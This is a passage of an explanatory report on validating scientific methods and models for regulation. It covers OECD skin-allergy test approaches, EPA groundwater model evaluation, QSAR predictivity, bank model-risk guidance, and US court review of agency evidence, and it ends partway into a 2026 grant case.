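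They also consider ring trials slow and expensive. But some methods fail when a second laboratory tries them, and it is better to discover this before a regulator relies on the results. A lack of money causes part of the delay. According to NICEATM's *ICCVAM Contributions to OECD Activities*, the officials who coordinate OECD's test guidelines called in January 2023 for "urgent mobilisation" of resources for testing methods outside the laboratory that developed them.

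OECD is revising its 2005 guidance. The ESTIV conference programme *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* says the new version will give clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation and more practical advice on training laboratories to use it. OECD expects to finish the revision in 2027.

### Replacing a mouse test for skin allergies

Some chemicals make people's skin allergic after contact, and regulators want to identify these "sensitisers" before they reach shampoos and cleaning products. For years the standard test used mice. Researchers apply the chemical to a mouse's ears and measure how much the immune cells in nearby lymph nodes multiply. If they multiply at least three times as much as in untreated mice, the chemical counts as a sensitiser.

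OECD's Guideline 497, first adopted in 2021, offers several ways to do without the mice. Each is a "defined approach", which combines results from several sources using a fixed rule. The simplest, called "2 out of 3", uses three laboratory tests that correspond to steps in the development of an allergy:

- whether the chemical binds to fragments of protein
- whether it activates skin cells
- whether it activates cells that resemble those of the immune system

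A chemical is classed as a sensitiser if at least two tests are positive, and as a non-sensitiser if at least two are negative. Results close to a cut-off count as uncertain, because a repeat test could easily fall on the other side. For example, the protein test is positive if the chemical uses up more than 6.38% of the fragments, but the OECD treats anything from 4.95% to 8.32% as borderline. If no two clear results agree, the outcome is inconclusive.

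To measure how well this worked, the OECD needed chemicals whose correct classification it already knew. A group of experts reviewed old mouse studies and agreed on a clear classification for 168 chemicals, 135 of them sensitisers and 33 non-sensitisers. Another group collected 2,277 results from tests on volunteers' skin, some from as early as the 1950s. Most of these tests used only one dose, which was often too high or too low to classify the chemical. The experts could agree on only 66 chemicals, and only 11 of those were non-sensitisers.

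OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) gives the results below. Sensitivity is the share of sensitisers that a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of non-sensitisers that it correctly identifies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Compared with | Chemicals | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
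|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 3 | Mouse data | 134 | 82% | 85% | 84% |
| 2 out of 3 | Human data | 55 | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| Mouse test | Human data | 56 | 94% | 22% | 58% |

The mouse test identified almost every human sensitiser, but it also wrongly flagged most of the harmless chemicals. The three laboratory tests together missed slightly more sensitisers but were much better at identifying harmless chemicals. If the OECD had compared the laboratory tests only with the mouse test, disagreements between them would have looked like errors in the laboratory tests, even though the laboratory tests were probably a better guide to what happens in people.

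The figures for the new approach leave out inconclusive results, which made up 20% of the 168 chemicals with mouse data. If OECD counts every chemical, sensitivity falls from 82% to 74% against the mouse data and from 89% to 83% against the human data. A company that gets an inconclusive result still needs another way to find out whether its chemical is safe.

### What if the reference data are wrong?

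The human specificity figures rest on very few chemicals. The 88% for the new approach corresponds to correctly identifying seven of eight harmless chemicals, and the 22% for the mouse test to two of nine. One more mistake would have reduced the 88% to 75%. By a standard statistical calculation, the new approach's true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. The gap between the two methods is probably not due to chance alone, but its size is quite uncertain.

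More human data would help, but it is difficult to justify exposing volunteers to a chemical to see whether they develop an allergy, which can last for life. The 2005 guidance warned that researchers often lack human data on harmless chemicals in particular, so they can't calculate how often a test wrongly identifies them as harmful.

The mouse data are more plentiful, but when a new test disagrees with them, either could be wrong. Such disagreements arose over chemicals that dissolve much better in fat than in water. Compared with the mouse data, the laboratory tests missed more sensitisers in this group than in others. Danish experts suggested that the chemicals weren't dissolving properly in the watery test liquids and so weren't reaching the cells. But most of the chemicals that the cell tests missed had killed cells, so they must have reached the cells. Human data then suggested that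 most of the mouse test's false alarms were in this group. Some of the new tests' apparent misses may therefore have been correct results. The OECD had human classifications for only 12 such chemicals, six of them harmless, so it could not reach a firm conclusion.

The choice of reference chemicals also affects the score. OECD's experts counted a chemical as harmless to mice only if researchers had tested it at a high concentration or had a good reason not to. When OECD tried looser criteria, the specificity of its defined approaches fell markedly. OECD took this as support for the strict criteria, since a chemical tested only at low concentrations may be an undetected sensitiser. That is reasonable, but strict criteria can also remove difficult cases and make a new method look better than it would in ordinary use.

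Some of the agreement with the mouse data is also less independent than it looks, because two of the other defined approaches in the guideline use predictions from software trained partly on mouse test results. Those approaches could therefore repeat the mouse test's mistakes. Compared against the human data, both correctly classified only 44% of harmless chemicals when their results were conclusive, half the rate of the 2 out of 3 approach.

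### Why is a method valid only for a particular use?

Van der Zalm and colleagues quote OECD's definition, under which a test method is "never valid in an absolute sense" but only for a defined purpose. OECD's *Guideline No. 497* therefore has three parts. The first covers whether a chemical is a sensitiser, the second covers how strong a sensitiser it is, and the third provides a starting dose for calculating a safe level of exposure.

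The 2 out of 3 approach answers only the first question. This may be enough to decide whether a product needs a warning label, but a company that wants to know how much of a fragrance it can put in a face cream needs a number. One of the approaches that use software also estimates strength. Of the 20 strong human sensitisers for which it gave a conclusive answer, it classified 13 correctly and put the other seven in the weaker class. That would be a minor problem if a regulator only wanted to know which chemicals to investigate further, but a serious one if it set stricter limits for strong sensitisers. None of these methods would help EPA with the solvent, because they don't assess liver damage.

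The purpose can affect how to read the same result. OECD normally treats borderline results in the 2 out of 3 approach as uncertain, but it also allows a version that counts borderline positives as positive. A regulator more worried about missing a sensitiser than about a false alarm might prefer that version.

US agencies call a test's purpose its "context of use", meaning the specific question and decision for which they will rely on the test. The term is central to the recent work of the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM), which brings together US agencies that use or require safety tests. ICCVAM (2023) described plans to update guidance from 1997, keep OECD's underlying principles, and make validation more flexible. The National Toxicology Program (NTP) reports that ten of the committee's 17 member agencies helped write the resulting report,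 published in 2024.

FDA has adopted the 2024 report's definition for medicines. FDA's draft *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (March 2026) describes validation as establishing a procedure's accuracy, reliability and relevance for a specific context of use, such as choosing the first dose to give to people or deciding how closely to monitor patients in a trial. The draft also lets a company submit results from a method that nobody has formally validated, if the method addresses a particular concern about the drug and FDA weighs it with the other evidence.

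This flexibility makes sense when a drug could harm people in a way that no established test can detect. A liver model made from human cells might reveal a danger years before anyone could organise and fund a ring trial. But the flexibility also means that the company may be the only one to have tried the method, so FDA's reviewers would have to do much of the checking that other laboratories and an outside panel would normally do.

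## How is a computer model validated before a rule relies on it?

Before a rule relies on a computer model, regulators need to know whether the model's output resembles what happens in the real world. Toxicologists can check a new test by sending coded samples to several laboratories, but the same exercise would reveal little about a model, because laboratories that run the same code on the same inputs should get the same answer.

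EPA has to use models because it must estimate what a rule will do before the rule takes effect. It also often lacks the time or money to measure everything it needs to know, as *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) explains. The National Research Council, then the research arm of the National Academies, wrote the report after EPA asked for advice on judging models.

### Verification, calibration and validation

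Suppose the solvent from the drinking-water example is leaking from a tank at an old factory, and EPA wants to know how much will reach a town's well over the next 20 years. A modeller writes equations for how groundwater moves and turns them into code.

Verification means checking that the code does what the modeller intended. The modeller can compare its output with a hand calculation, or set the leak to zero and see whether the well stays clean. A second programmer can check the code for mistakes. After each correction the team repeats its earlier tests, because fixing one fault can introduce another. Verification is harder when one model feeds another, because the first may produce a figure in kilograms that the second treats as grams, and a linked system rarely has a simple case with a known answer. The National Research Council warned that basic tests like these catch only gross faults.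 Code can also solve its equations correctly even though they are the wrong equations for that piece of ground.

Calibration means adjusting uncertain values until the model's output matches measurements. Nobody knows exactly how easily water moves through the rock between the tank and the well, so the modeller tries physically plausible values until the model reproduces the concentrations measured from 2005 to 2014. Groundwater modellers routinely calibrate their models, while air-quality modellers avoid it. A close fit after calibration is weak evidence that the model is right, because the modeller chose the values to produce that fit.

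Validation, in the narrow sense, means testing the model on data that nobody used to build it. For example, the modeller could set aside the measurements from 2015 to 2024, run the calibrated model for those years and compare its predictions with the measurements. The usual measure of fit is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and observed values. If the fit is poor and the modeller adjusts the model again, the reserved data have become calibration data, and validating the adjusted model requires measurements that have not yet been used.

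### Can anyone prove that a model is true?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that modelers almost always adjust a model again after testing it on reserved data, so most of these supposed tests are really more calibration. Their larger argument was that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true.

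"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (Oreskes et al., 1994) distinguishes closed systems from open ones. A mathematical proof is closed because it depends only on the meanings of its symbols, whereas a groundwater model is open because it depends on facts about the rock that nobody fully knows. Geologists could learn more by drilling holes, but drilling enough of them would change how the water flows. The modeller therefore has to fill the gaps with assumptions, and if a prediction fails, it may be impossible to tell which assumption was wrong.

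A successful prediction doesn't prove that a model is right. Oreskes and colleagues illustrate this with a person who promises to stay at home if it rains. A visitor who finds that person at home can't conclude that it is raining, because the person may have stayed in for another reason. Similarly, different models can produce the same correct output, and two mistakes in one model can cancel each other out.

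Mistakes that cancel out can mislead a regulator. Suppose the tank really leaks 20 kilograms of solvent a year and soil bacteria destroy half of it, so 10 kilograms reach the well. A modeller who doesn't know about the bacteria could assume a leak of 10 kilograms and match the measurements. EPA then considers a rule that would stop 5 kilograms a year from leaking. The model predicts that the rule would cut the amount reaching the well to 5 kilograms, but it would really fall only to 7.5.

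A model that is right about the past can still fail later if the climate or the land changes. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared old forecasts from groundwater models with what happened. None of the forecasts was accurate. Some modellers had misunderstood the system, while others had not foreseen an important change or had calibrated the model on too short a run of data.

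Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can confirm a model only to some degree. They wanted scientists to stop calling models "validated", because the word encourages people to look for a positive result. Scientists working on nuclear waste disposal had, for example, defined the first step of validation as a strategy for showing that a site complied with the regulations.

The logic is sound, but it applies to every scientific theory, as Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge, so it gives EPA no particular reason to distrust models. Without the model, the agency would still have to predict something about the well, and its assumptions would be harder to see. The failed forecasts are more worrying in practice, although five studies are too few to show how often models fail. Other modellers never agreed on the vocabulary. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered validation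 essential, others possible and others impossible.

### Judging a model by its purpose

The National Research Council accepted much of this argument. It preferred the word "evaluation", which doesn't imply a favourable outcome, and described models as tools to inform decisions "rather than as machines to generate truth". On this view EPA needs to show that the groundwater model rests on accepted science, behaves enough like the real aquifer, and is good enough for the decision at hand, but not that it is true. FDA has since built its framework for AI models in drug applications around a similar idea.

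The council also wanted evaluation to continue for as long as an agency uses a model. Evaluation at EPA had usually begun only once someone was building or applying the model. By then, a reviewer may take for granted the basic picture of how the system works, such as whether soil bacteria matter. Limited evidence from groundwater modelling suggested that new data overturn this picture in 20% to 30% of analyses, and calibration cannot fix a model based on the wrong picture.

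In the 1980s and early 1990s, EPA's ozone models agreed well with measured ozone by any statistical test, but only because the models' errors tended to offset one another. The council therefore distinguished getting the right answer from getting it for the right reason. Its third aim was transparency, meaning that reviewers and informed members of the public can understand how the model works.

These aims conflict, because more detail may help a model give the right answer for the right reason, but it also makes the model harder to follow and adds uncertain values that the available data may not be enough to estimate. An EPA modeller told the council that outside groups ask for their concerns to be included in a model even when this doesn't change the results. The council thought modellers often added too much, and recommended that a regulatory model be no more complicated than the decision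 requires.

It also recommended that EPA write an evaluation plan for every model it uses in regulation. The plan would set out the model's intended use, the data for checking it, the events that would trigger a major revision, and who is responsible. For many models, peer reviewers should not only read the documentation but also inspect the code, compare results with known cases and run the model themselves on several problems. EPA should also check how well its older models had predicted, which it had rarely done. This last recommendation probably deserves the most attention, because it most directly addresses the failed groundwater forecasts.

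EPA's *Guidance on the Development, Evaluation, and Application of Environmental Models* (2009) drew on the council's report. It recommends peer review, planned quality checks, uncertainty analysis, and "corroboration", which means comparing the model with data. EPA offices can depart from its recommendations. EPA still listed the guidance on its website in March 2026.

Judging a model by its fitness for purpose requires someone to decide how accurate is accurate enough, and a modeller who finds that a model can't meet a target may be tempted to loosen the target. Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated this weakness. EPA could reduce the risk by setting the target before anyone sees the results. For instance, it might require the groundwater model to predict the reserved measurements to within a factor of two.

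### The OECD's principles for predicting toxicity

Other models, called quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs), predict what a chemical does from its molecular structure. A simple one might predict how poisonous a chemical is to fish from how well it dissolves in fat. These models are quick and cheap and avoid animal testing, so regulators use them to decide which chemicals to test first and sometimes to substitute for a missing test.

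In November 2004, OECD countries agreed on five kinds of information that should accompany such a model. OECD (2007) explains them in detail.

1. A defined endpoint, meaning the exact effect that the model predicts. "Toxic to fish" is too vague, because laboratories may have used different species and exposure times.
2. An unambiguous algorithm, so that someone else can reproduce the prediction. Companies that sell models don't always publish theirs.
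3. A defined domain of applicability, the range of chemicals for which the model gives reliable predictions.
4. Statistics on the model's performance, covering goodness-of-fit, robustness and predictivity.
5. A biological or chemical reason why the structure should cause the effect, where the developers can give one.

The fourth principle combines three tests. Goodness-of-fit is how closely a model matches the training set, the chemicals its developers used to build it. Robustness is how well the model still performs when the developers change the training set slightly. Predictivity is how well it predicts the properties of chemicals outside the training set.

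A model can fit its training data well but predict left-out data poorly. The OECD describes a model built from 11 chemicals, using three numbers for each molecule. It accounted for 91.8% of the variation in its training data. When analysts left out one chemical at a time and predicted it from the other ten, the figure fell to 81.5%. When they left out two at a time, it fell to 67.0%. One of the three numbers was the square of another, and a further check showed that the three were so strongly correlated that the model should be rejected.

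Developers can also shuffle the results at random among the chemicals and rebuild the model. If the rebuilt model fits almost as well as the original, the original fit was probably luck.

The principles list the information that should be provided about a model, but they don't set a pass mark, so a model can fall short of them and still be useful. Dutch researchers examined ECOSAR, a system that EPA uses to predict harm to aquatic life, and found that 96 of its 123 models fell short of the principles. ECOSAR still made accurate and useful predictions. EPA had learned to trust it through years of experience, but outsiders couldn't check all the data behind it because some were confidential.

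### What does a predictivity score of 0.8 mean?

The OECD's measure of external predictivity compares a model with a very simple rival, which is to guess the training set's average for every new chemical:

score = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared deviations from the training average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. In the invented example below, toxicity runs from 0 to 10 and the training average is 4. None of the five chemicals was in the training set.

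| Chemical | Measured toxicity | Predicted toxicity | Squared error | Squared deviation from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 10 | 50 |

The score is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. The totals are already sums of squares, so they don't need to be squared again. The model's total squared error is 80% lower than that of the simple guess.

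Another test chemical, F, contains a reactive group that none of the training chemicals had. Its measured toxicity is 9, but the model does not account for that group and predicts 1. The squared error is 64 and the squared deviation is 25, so adding F raises the totals to 74 and 75 and lowers the score to 1 − 74/75, or about 0.01. For F alone, the score would be 1 − 64/25, or −1.56, which means guessing the average would have been much more accurate than using the model.

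The model was the same in both calculations. It still works for chemicals like A to E, but F lies outside its applicability domain, and someone who knew only the score of 0.8 would have had no warning of this. Developers can often raise a score by defining the domain more narrowly, so a regulator needs to see the score and the domain together.

The choice of test chemicals also affects the score. If the five original chemicals had been more alike, with a total squared deviation of 12.5, the same total error of 10 would have given a score of 0.2. Scores from different test sets are therefore hard to compare. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) revisited the subject and found no scientific consensus on how to measure external predictivity.

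A valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction, so under the framework, regulators check each prediction separately. The user must have entered the right chemical structure, the chemical should be inside the model's domain, and the prediction should be reliable and suit the regulatory purpose. Regulators should normally set aside a prediction for a chemical clearly outside the domain. They should also check whether information from the test chemicals leaked into the model during development, since that would make its test score too high.

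A prediction that a chemical is harmless needs particular care. Some models look for fragments of a molecule that are known to cause harm and return "no effect" if they find none. For chemical F, that result could mean that it contains a dangerous fragment the developers had never seen.

The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024) added a standard form for reporting conclusions that combine several predictions. *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*, from COM, a group of British experts on DNA damage, goes further and describes combining predictions with experimental data in a weight-of-evidence assessment. Including experimental data seems wise because the error for a single chemical can be as large as it was for F.

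### Independent challenge in banks

The OECD tells developers what to disclose but leaves each country's regulators to decide who should check it. Bank supervisors have written much more about who should do the checking. Banks use models to estimate how many borrowers will default and how much an investment could lose. The people who build or use a model may earn more if its results are optimistic.

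In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model validation, usually called SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It is probably the best-known official statement of independent validation for models, but it governs banks and has never applied to the evidence that EPA or any other agency uses for its own rules.

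The central idea of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The challengers needed the right incentives, enough competence, and enough influence for the bank to act on what they found. As a rule, the people who validated a model should not have developed or used it, and should have no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent person reviewed it critically. Banks were also supposed to review each model at least once a year.

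The requirement that reviewers have influence is easy to overlook. Outside experts who review EPA's groundwater model may have no conflicts of interest and know the subject well, but they can't stop the agency from using the model. Under OMB's peer review rules, they can usually expect a written reply at most.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It keeps the term "effective challenge" and still calls for expertise, standing and "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". But it says the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". It replaces the annual review with timing that depends on the model. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

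Putting rigour first makes some sense, because a separate validation department can approve models without looking at them closely. But an outsider can see from an organisation chart whether the validator reports to the developer's boss, and would have to examine the work itself to judge its rigour. The new wording may suit banks that want to spend less on review.

SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The 2011 text was also guidance without the force of law, but it contained no promise to withhold such criticism.

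Under SR 26-2, a bank should validate a model it buys even if the vendor refuses to reveal the code or data. The bank can do this itself or have an outside party do it, and should keep comparing the model's output with real results. The same approach would be useful to any agency that buys a model. EPA, for example, could apply it to a commercial toxicity model.

### Which AI models does the guidance cover?

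In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies exclude generative AI (such as LLMs) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some autonomy) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to decide on suitable controls for these systems. Other AI, such as a machine-learning model that predicts defaults, remains covered. Rapid change is a fair reason not to write detailed technical rules, but a poor one for leaving out effective challenge, since that principle does not depend on how a model works.

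OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new text, announced that the agencies would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including these two kinds. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, acted first. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A week later, state attorneys general urged Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) took a calmer view, arguing that examiners could use some of their existing tools to make sure AI operates safely.

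By early November the OCC had partly filled the gap with a framework for examiners evaluating banks' use of what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in activities such as lending decisions and fraud detection (OCC 2026). The framework has sections on extending model risk management, on testing, and on internal audit and "independent challenge", so a form of the 2011 principle has returned for some of the systems that SR 26-2 left out. Its controls and risk tiers are illustrative. Like the earlier texts, it concerns what banks do, so it would not apply if EPA used an LLM to review studies of the solvent.

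### The British government's rules for its own models

The United Kingdom has guidance that covers the government's own analysis. In 2012 the Department for Transport had to cancel the award of a major rail franchise after finding mistakes in how it had modelled the bidders' financial risk. The Treasury then reviewed how departments checked their models, and in 2015 it published the Aqua Book, a guide to producing reliable analysis for government.

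The Aqua Book separates three roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis and explains what decision it will support. The analyst designs, builds and tests the model. The assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, checks that the testing was adequate and tells the commissioner about any remaining weaknesses. For the solvent, the official drafting the limit would be the commissioner and the groundwater modeller would be the analyst. The assurer might be a hydrologist from another team.

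This arrangement makes the commissioner responsible too. A model can be free of coding errors and still be unsuitable, for example if an official wanted to know about the next 50 years and the analyst modelled only 20. The Aqua Book calls the check for errors "verification" and the check for suitability "validation", so its "validation" is closer to the National Research Council's "evaluation" than to a test on reserved data.

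The amount of checking depends on the risk. A simple calculation for a minor decision may need only careful testing by the analyst and a second look by a colleague. A complex model behind an expensive or controversial policy may need reviewers from outside the department, or a full external audit. Departments can't review every model that thoroughly, so some rule of this kind is unavoidable. But someone has to judge the risk before anyone has examined the model closely, and a department in a hurry has a reason to judge it low.

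The assurer is also less independent than a bank's validator was meant to be under SR 11-7. The Aqua Book requires the assurer to be separate from the analyst, but the assurer can work in the same department as the commissioner and answer to the same minister. That separation is probably enough to catch calculation errors. But if the minister has already announced the policy, a reviewer from outside the department would find it easier to report that the model doesn't support it.

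## How do courts test the scientific evidence behind a rule?

Courts can stop a rule, whereas expert reviewers can usually only criticise the evidence behind it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, someone harmed by a federal rule can ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious", which means unreasonable or not reasonably explained. A company that thinks EPA misread the rat study of the solvent would usually have to sue over the final limit in this way, because courts have mostly refused to enforce the Information Quality Act.

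Judges compare the agency's explanation with the documents in the rulemaking record. They don't hold a trial on the science, and they normally hear no witnesses.

### The State Farm test

The leading case concerned car safety. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. In 1981, under a new president, the department's road safety agency cancelled the order before it took effect. Carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and passengers could permanently unhook most of these belts. The agency said it could no longer predict that the order would lead many more people to wear a belt.

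Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone, since it had earlier found that they save lives. Five also rejected the agency's reasoning about belts. It had treated detachable automatic belts like ordinary ones, which people must fasten each time, even though an automatic belt stays on until someone unhooks it, so laziness would increase its use. The agency could act under uncertainty, but it had to explain why the available evidence supported cancelling the order, not just cite "substantial uncertainty".

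The Court listed four signs that a decision is arbitrary:

- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- it entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
- its explanation contradicts the evidence before it
- its decision is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it

The third is the most useful against bad science. Suppose the toxicologist's report in EPA's record gives the solvent's harmless dose as 1 milligram, but EPA's calculation starts from 0.1. The company could show the court the mismatch, and EPA would probably lose. But the company would probably lose if it argued that EPA should have preferred a mouse study that points to a looser limit, and EPA had given a sensible reason for choosing the rat study.

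If a challenger wins in court, the agency can usually reconsider the rule and reach the same result if it gives better reasons.

### Why do courts defer most on predictions?

In the same month as *State Farm*, the Supreme Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told the boards that license power plants to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody could test this assumption because no permanent burial site existed. An appeals court struck it down, but the Supreme Court unanimously restored it because the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same analysis. The Court added that judges must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions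 "at the frontiers of science".

The Court repeated this in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil from a remote part of Utah. The federal railway regulator had written an environmental review of about 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that it didn't sufficiently analyze the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part disagreed with the appeals court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told judges not to "micromanage" an agency's choices about the scope and detail of such a review if they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. The case concerned a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects but not to prevent them, so it doesn't directly change how courts review a drinking-water limit, though government lawyers defending such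 a limit will probably quote it.

Judges are not scientists, which is a good argument for deferring to agencies. In *Ohio v. EPA*, a 2024 case about nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, the Supreme Court's opinion repeatedly called them nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas, until the Court corrected the published version. The case also shows that deference has limits. Five justices put EPA's plan on hold because they thought the agency had not explained whether its cost calculations would still hold if some states dropped out. The four dissenters read the same documents and thought EPA's method hardly depended on the number of states. A reader who knew how the calculation worked could have settled much of that disagreement by rerunning it with fewer states.

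Courts defer most to agencies on claims that nobody has been able to check. A prediction about buried waste needs more outside scrutiny than a laboratory measurement, but gets less. Deference also gives agencies a reason to present policy choices as technical predictions. The *Baltimore Gas* decision partly addresses these problems, because the Court gave weight to the commission's candour about what it didn't know. An agency that hides the uncertainty in its forecast has a weaker claim to deference.

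Courts also still defer to agencies on science after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading, but it left in place the more lenient review of an agency's factual findings.

### What must an agency show to commenters?

Outsiders can't criticise a study they haven't seen, and in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the D.C. Circuit held that an agency can't base a rule on data that to a critical degree are "known only to the agency". EPA had limited the dust that new cement plants could emit, based partly on tests at existing plants. Manufacturers obtained the details of those tests only after EPA had issued the limits. An engineer for one company then found what looked like serious flaws in the methods, and EPA didn't answer the criticism. The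 court sent the limits back to EPA.

The duty covers methods as well as results. In 2005 the federal agency that regulates lorry safety issued a rule that let drivers spend 11 hours a day at the wheel, one more than the traditional limit. It also let them restart their weekly allowance of hours after 34 hours off duty. The agency justified both changes with a model of how crash risk rises with fatigue. But it didn't disclose how the model estimated the effect of each extra hour of driving, an important part of the model, until it published the final rule.

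In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007), the D.C. Circuit struck down both provisions. A court can overlook a failure to disclose that made no difference, but the consumer group Public Citizen, one of the challengers, had shown that it would have raised substantial objections if the agency had given it the chance. The court also found that the agency had not explained why its model left out the tiredness that builds up over a week of longer hours. Within months, the agency reissued the same two provisions with a fuller explanation.

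An agency also can't rely on part of a study and hide the rest. In *American Radio Relay League v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), amateur radio operators challenged a rule on sending internet signals through power lines, which can interfere with radio reception. The commission had relied on five studies by its own staff but blacked out parts of them, saying those parts were internal opinions. The D.C. Circuit ordered it to release the blacked-out parts for comment, reasoning that an agency may keep its staff's deliberations private but not parts of a study it relies on. The court also made the commission explain why it had kept an old figure for how quickly the interference fades with distance when newer measurements suggested it fades more slowly.

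These cases are consistent with the D.C. Circuit's 2002 decision that EPA could rely on published air pollution studies without their raw data, but the distinction is narrow. If EPA had reanalysed the participants' records itself and based its limit on the result, it would have had to disclose the reanalysis.

The duty is old, but its legal basis is contested. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish only the terms or substance of a proposed rule, or a description of the subjects and issues involved. In 1978 the Supreme Court told lower courts not to add procedures that the Act doesn't contain. Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote separately in the radio case that the *Portland Cement* doctrine was inconsistent with the Act's text. Defenders of the doctrine reply that the Act also gives the public a chance to comment, which is of little use if the agency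 withholds its evidence. Kavanaugh may have the better reading of the text, but without the doctrine an agency could meet its duty to consult while making expert criticism impossible. H.R. 6329, the information-quality bill awaiting action in the Senate, would reduce that risk by directing agencies to put the critical factual material behind a rule in its public file.

### Can an agency find better evidence later?

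An agency generally has to defend a rule on the reasons it gave when it made the rule. The Supreme Court set out this principle in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). If EPA based the solvent limit on the rat study alone and a court found that study unusable, EPA's lawyers could not defend the limit by pointing to the studies of contaminated towns. EPA would have to explain what the town studies show and decide again.

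This restriction matters because outsiders can check only the reasons that an agency has stated. If the agency's lawyers could replace a discredited study with a new one in court, the public would have commented on the wrong evidence, and judges would be the first to assess the new study. The restriction can still seem wasteful when the second set of reasons is good.

### When has a court rejected a model?

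Courts let agencies use simplified, imperfect models. They usually reject a model only if it bears no rational relation to what it is supposed to describe.

In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit overturned EPA's classification of MDI, a chemical used to make polyurethane foam, as a high-risk air pollutant. To estimate how much MDI people near a factory would breathe, EPA had used a general model of how pollutants spread through the air. The model treated MDI as a gas, but the manufacturers had pointed out that it is a solid at ordinary outdoor temperatures. The court accepted that EPA need not justify a general model afresh for every chemical. But it said the agency must respond when someone presents detailed evidence that the model doesn't fit, and it found that EPA had not adequately answered the manufacturers' objection.

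Toxicologists would say that MDI lay outside the model's applicability domain. The judges needed to know only one physical fact about the chemical and one assumption in the model, both of which the challengers had supplied. They didn't need to know the toxicologists' term or examine the model's equations.

A forecast can also fail in court when later data cast doubt on it. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA*, decided in 2001, the same court reviewed EPA's projections of how much fuel power plants in each state would burn in 2007. It accepted the computer model behind them but sent the projections back, because plants in some states were already burning more than EPA had projected for 2007 and the agency had not explained why its figures were still reasonable. EPA kept the projections, gave a fuller explanation and won when the dispute returned to court in 2004.

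Neither court ran a model. A judge can see that a solid is not a gas, or that this year's figure is higher than the forecast for a later year, but would be very unlikely to notice from the documents that two errors in the groundwater model cancel each other out. A judge also would not have noticed the programming error in the Six Cities study, which auditors found by working through original data that no court reviewing EPA's air limits had.

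Courts therefore depend on the people who sue, who must have suffered an injury, pay lawyers and usually experts, and find the mistake. In most rule cases, they or someone else must also have raised the objection during the comment period. A solvent manufacturer facing large costs from a rule can afford to sue. People who drink from contaminated wells may have as much at stake but much less money. Courts therefore probably catch more of the errors that make rules too strict than of those that make them too weak, except where an advocacy group takes up the case.

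### The missing studies in *Hennepin County v. HHS*

In August 2026 a federal judge in Washington dealt with a case about grants to reduce teenage pregnancy, in which the evidence at issue apparently did not exist. Congress has paid for local programmes of this kind since 2010, and it provided $101 million for 2026. The statute requires three-quarters of the money left after support costs to go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The rest is for developing and testing new approaches.

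On 23 June the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for new grants, which would require programmes to teach abstinence and "body literacy", by which HHS meant understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later it cancelled nearly all the existing grants, which had about two years left to run. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a non-profit that promotes sex education sued in July.

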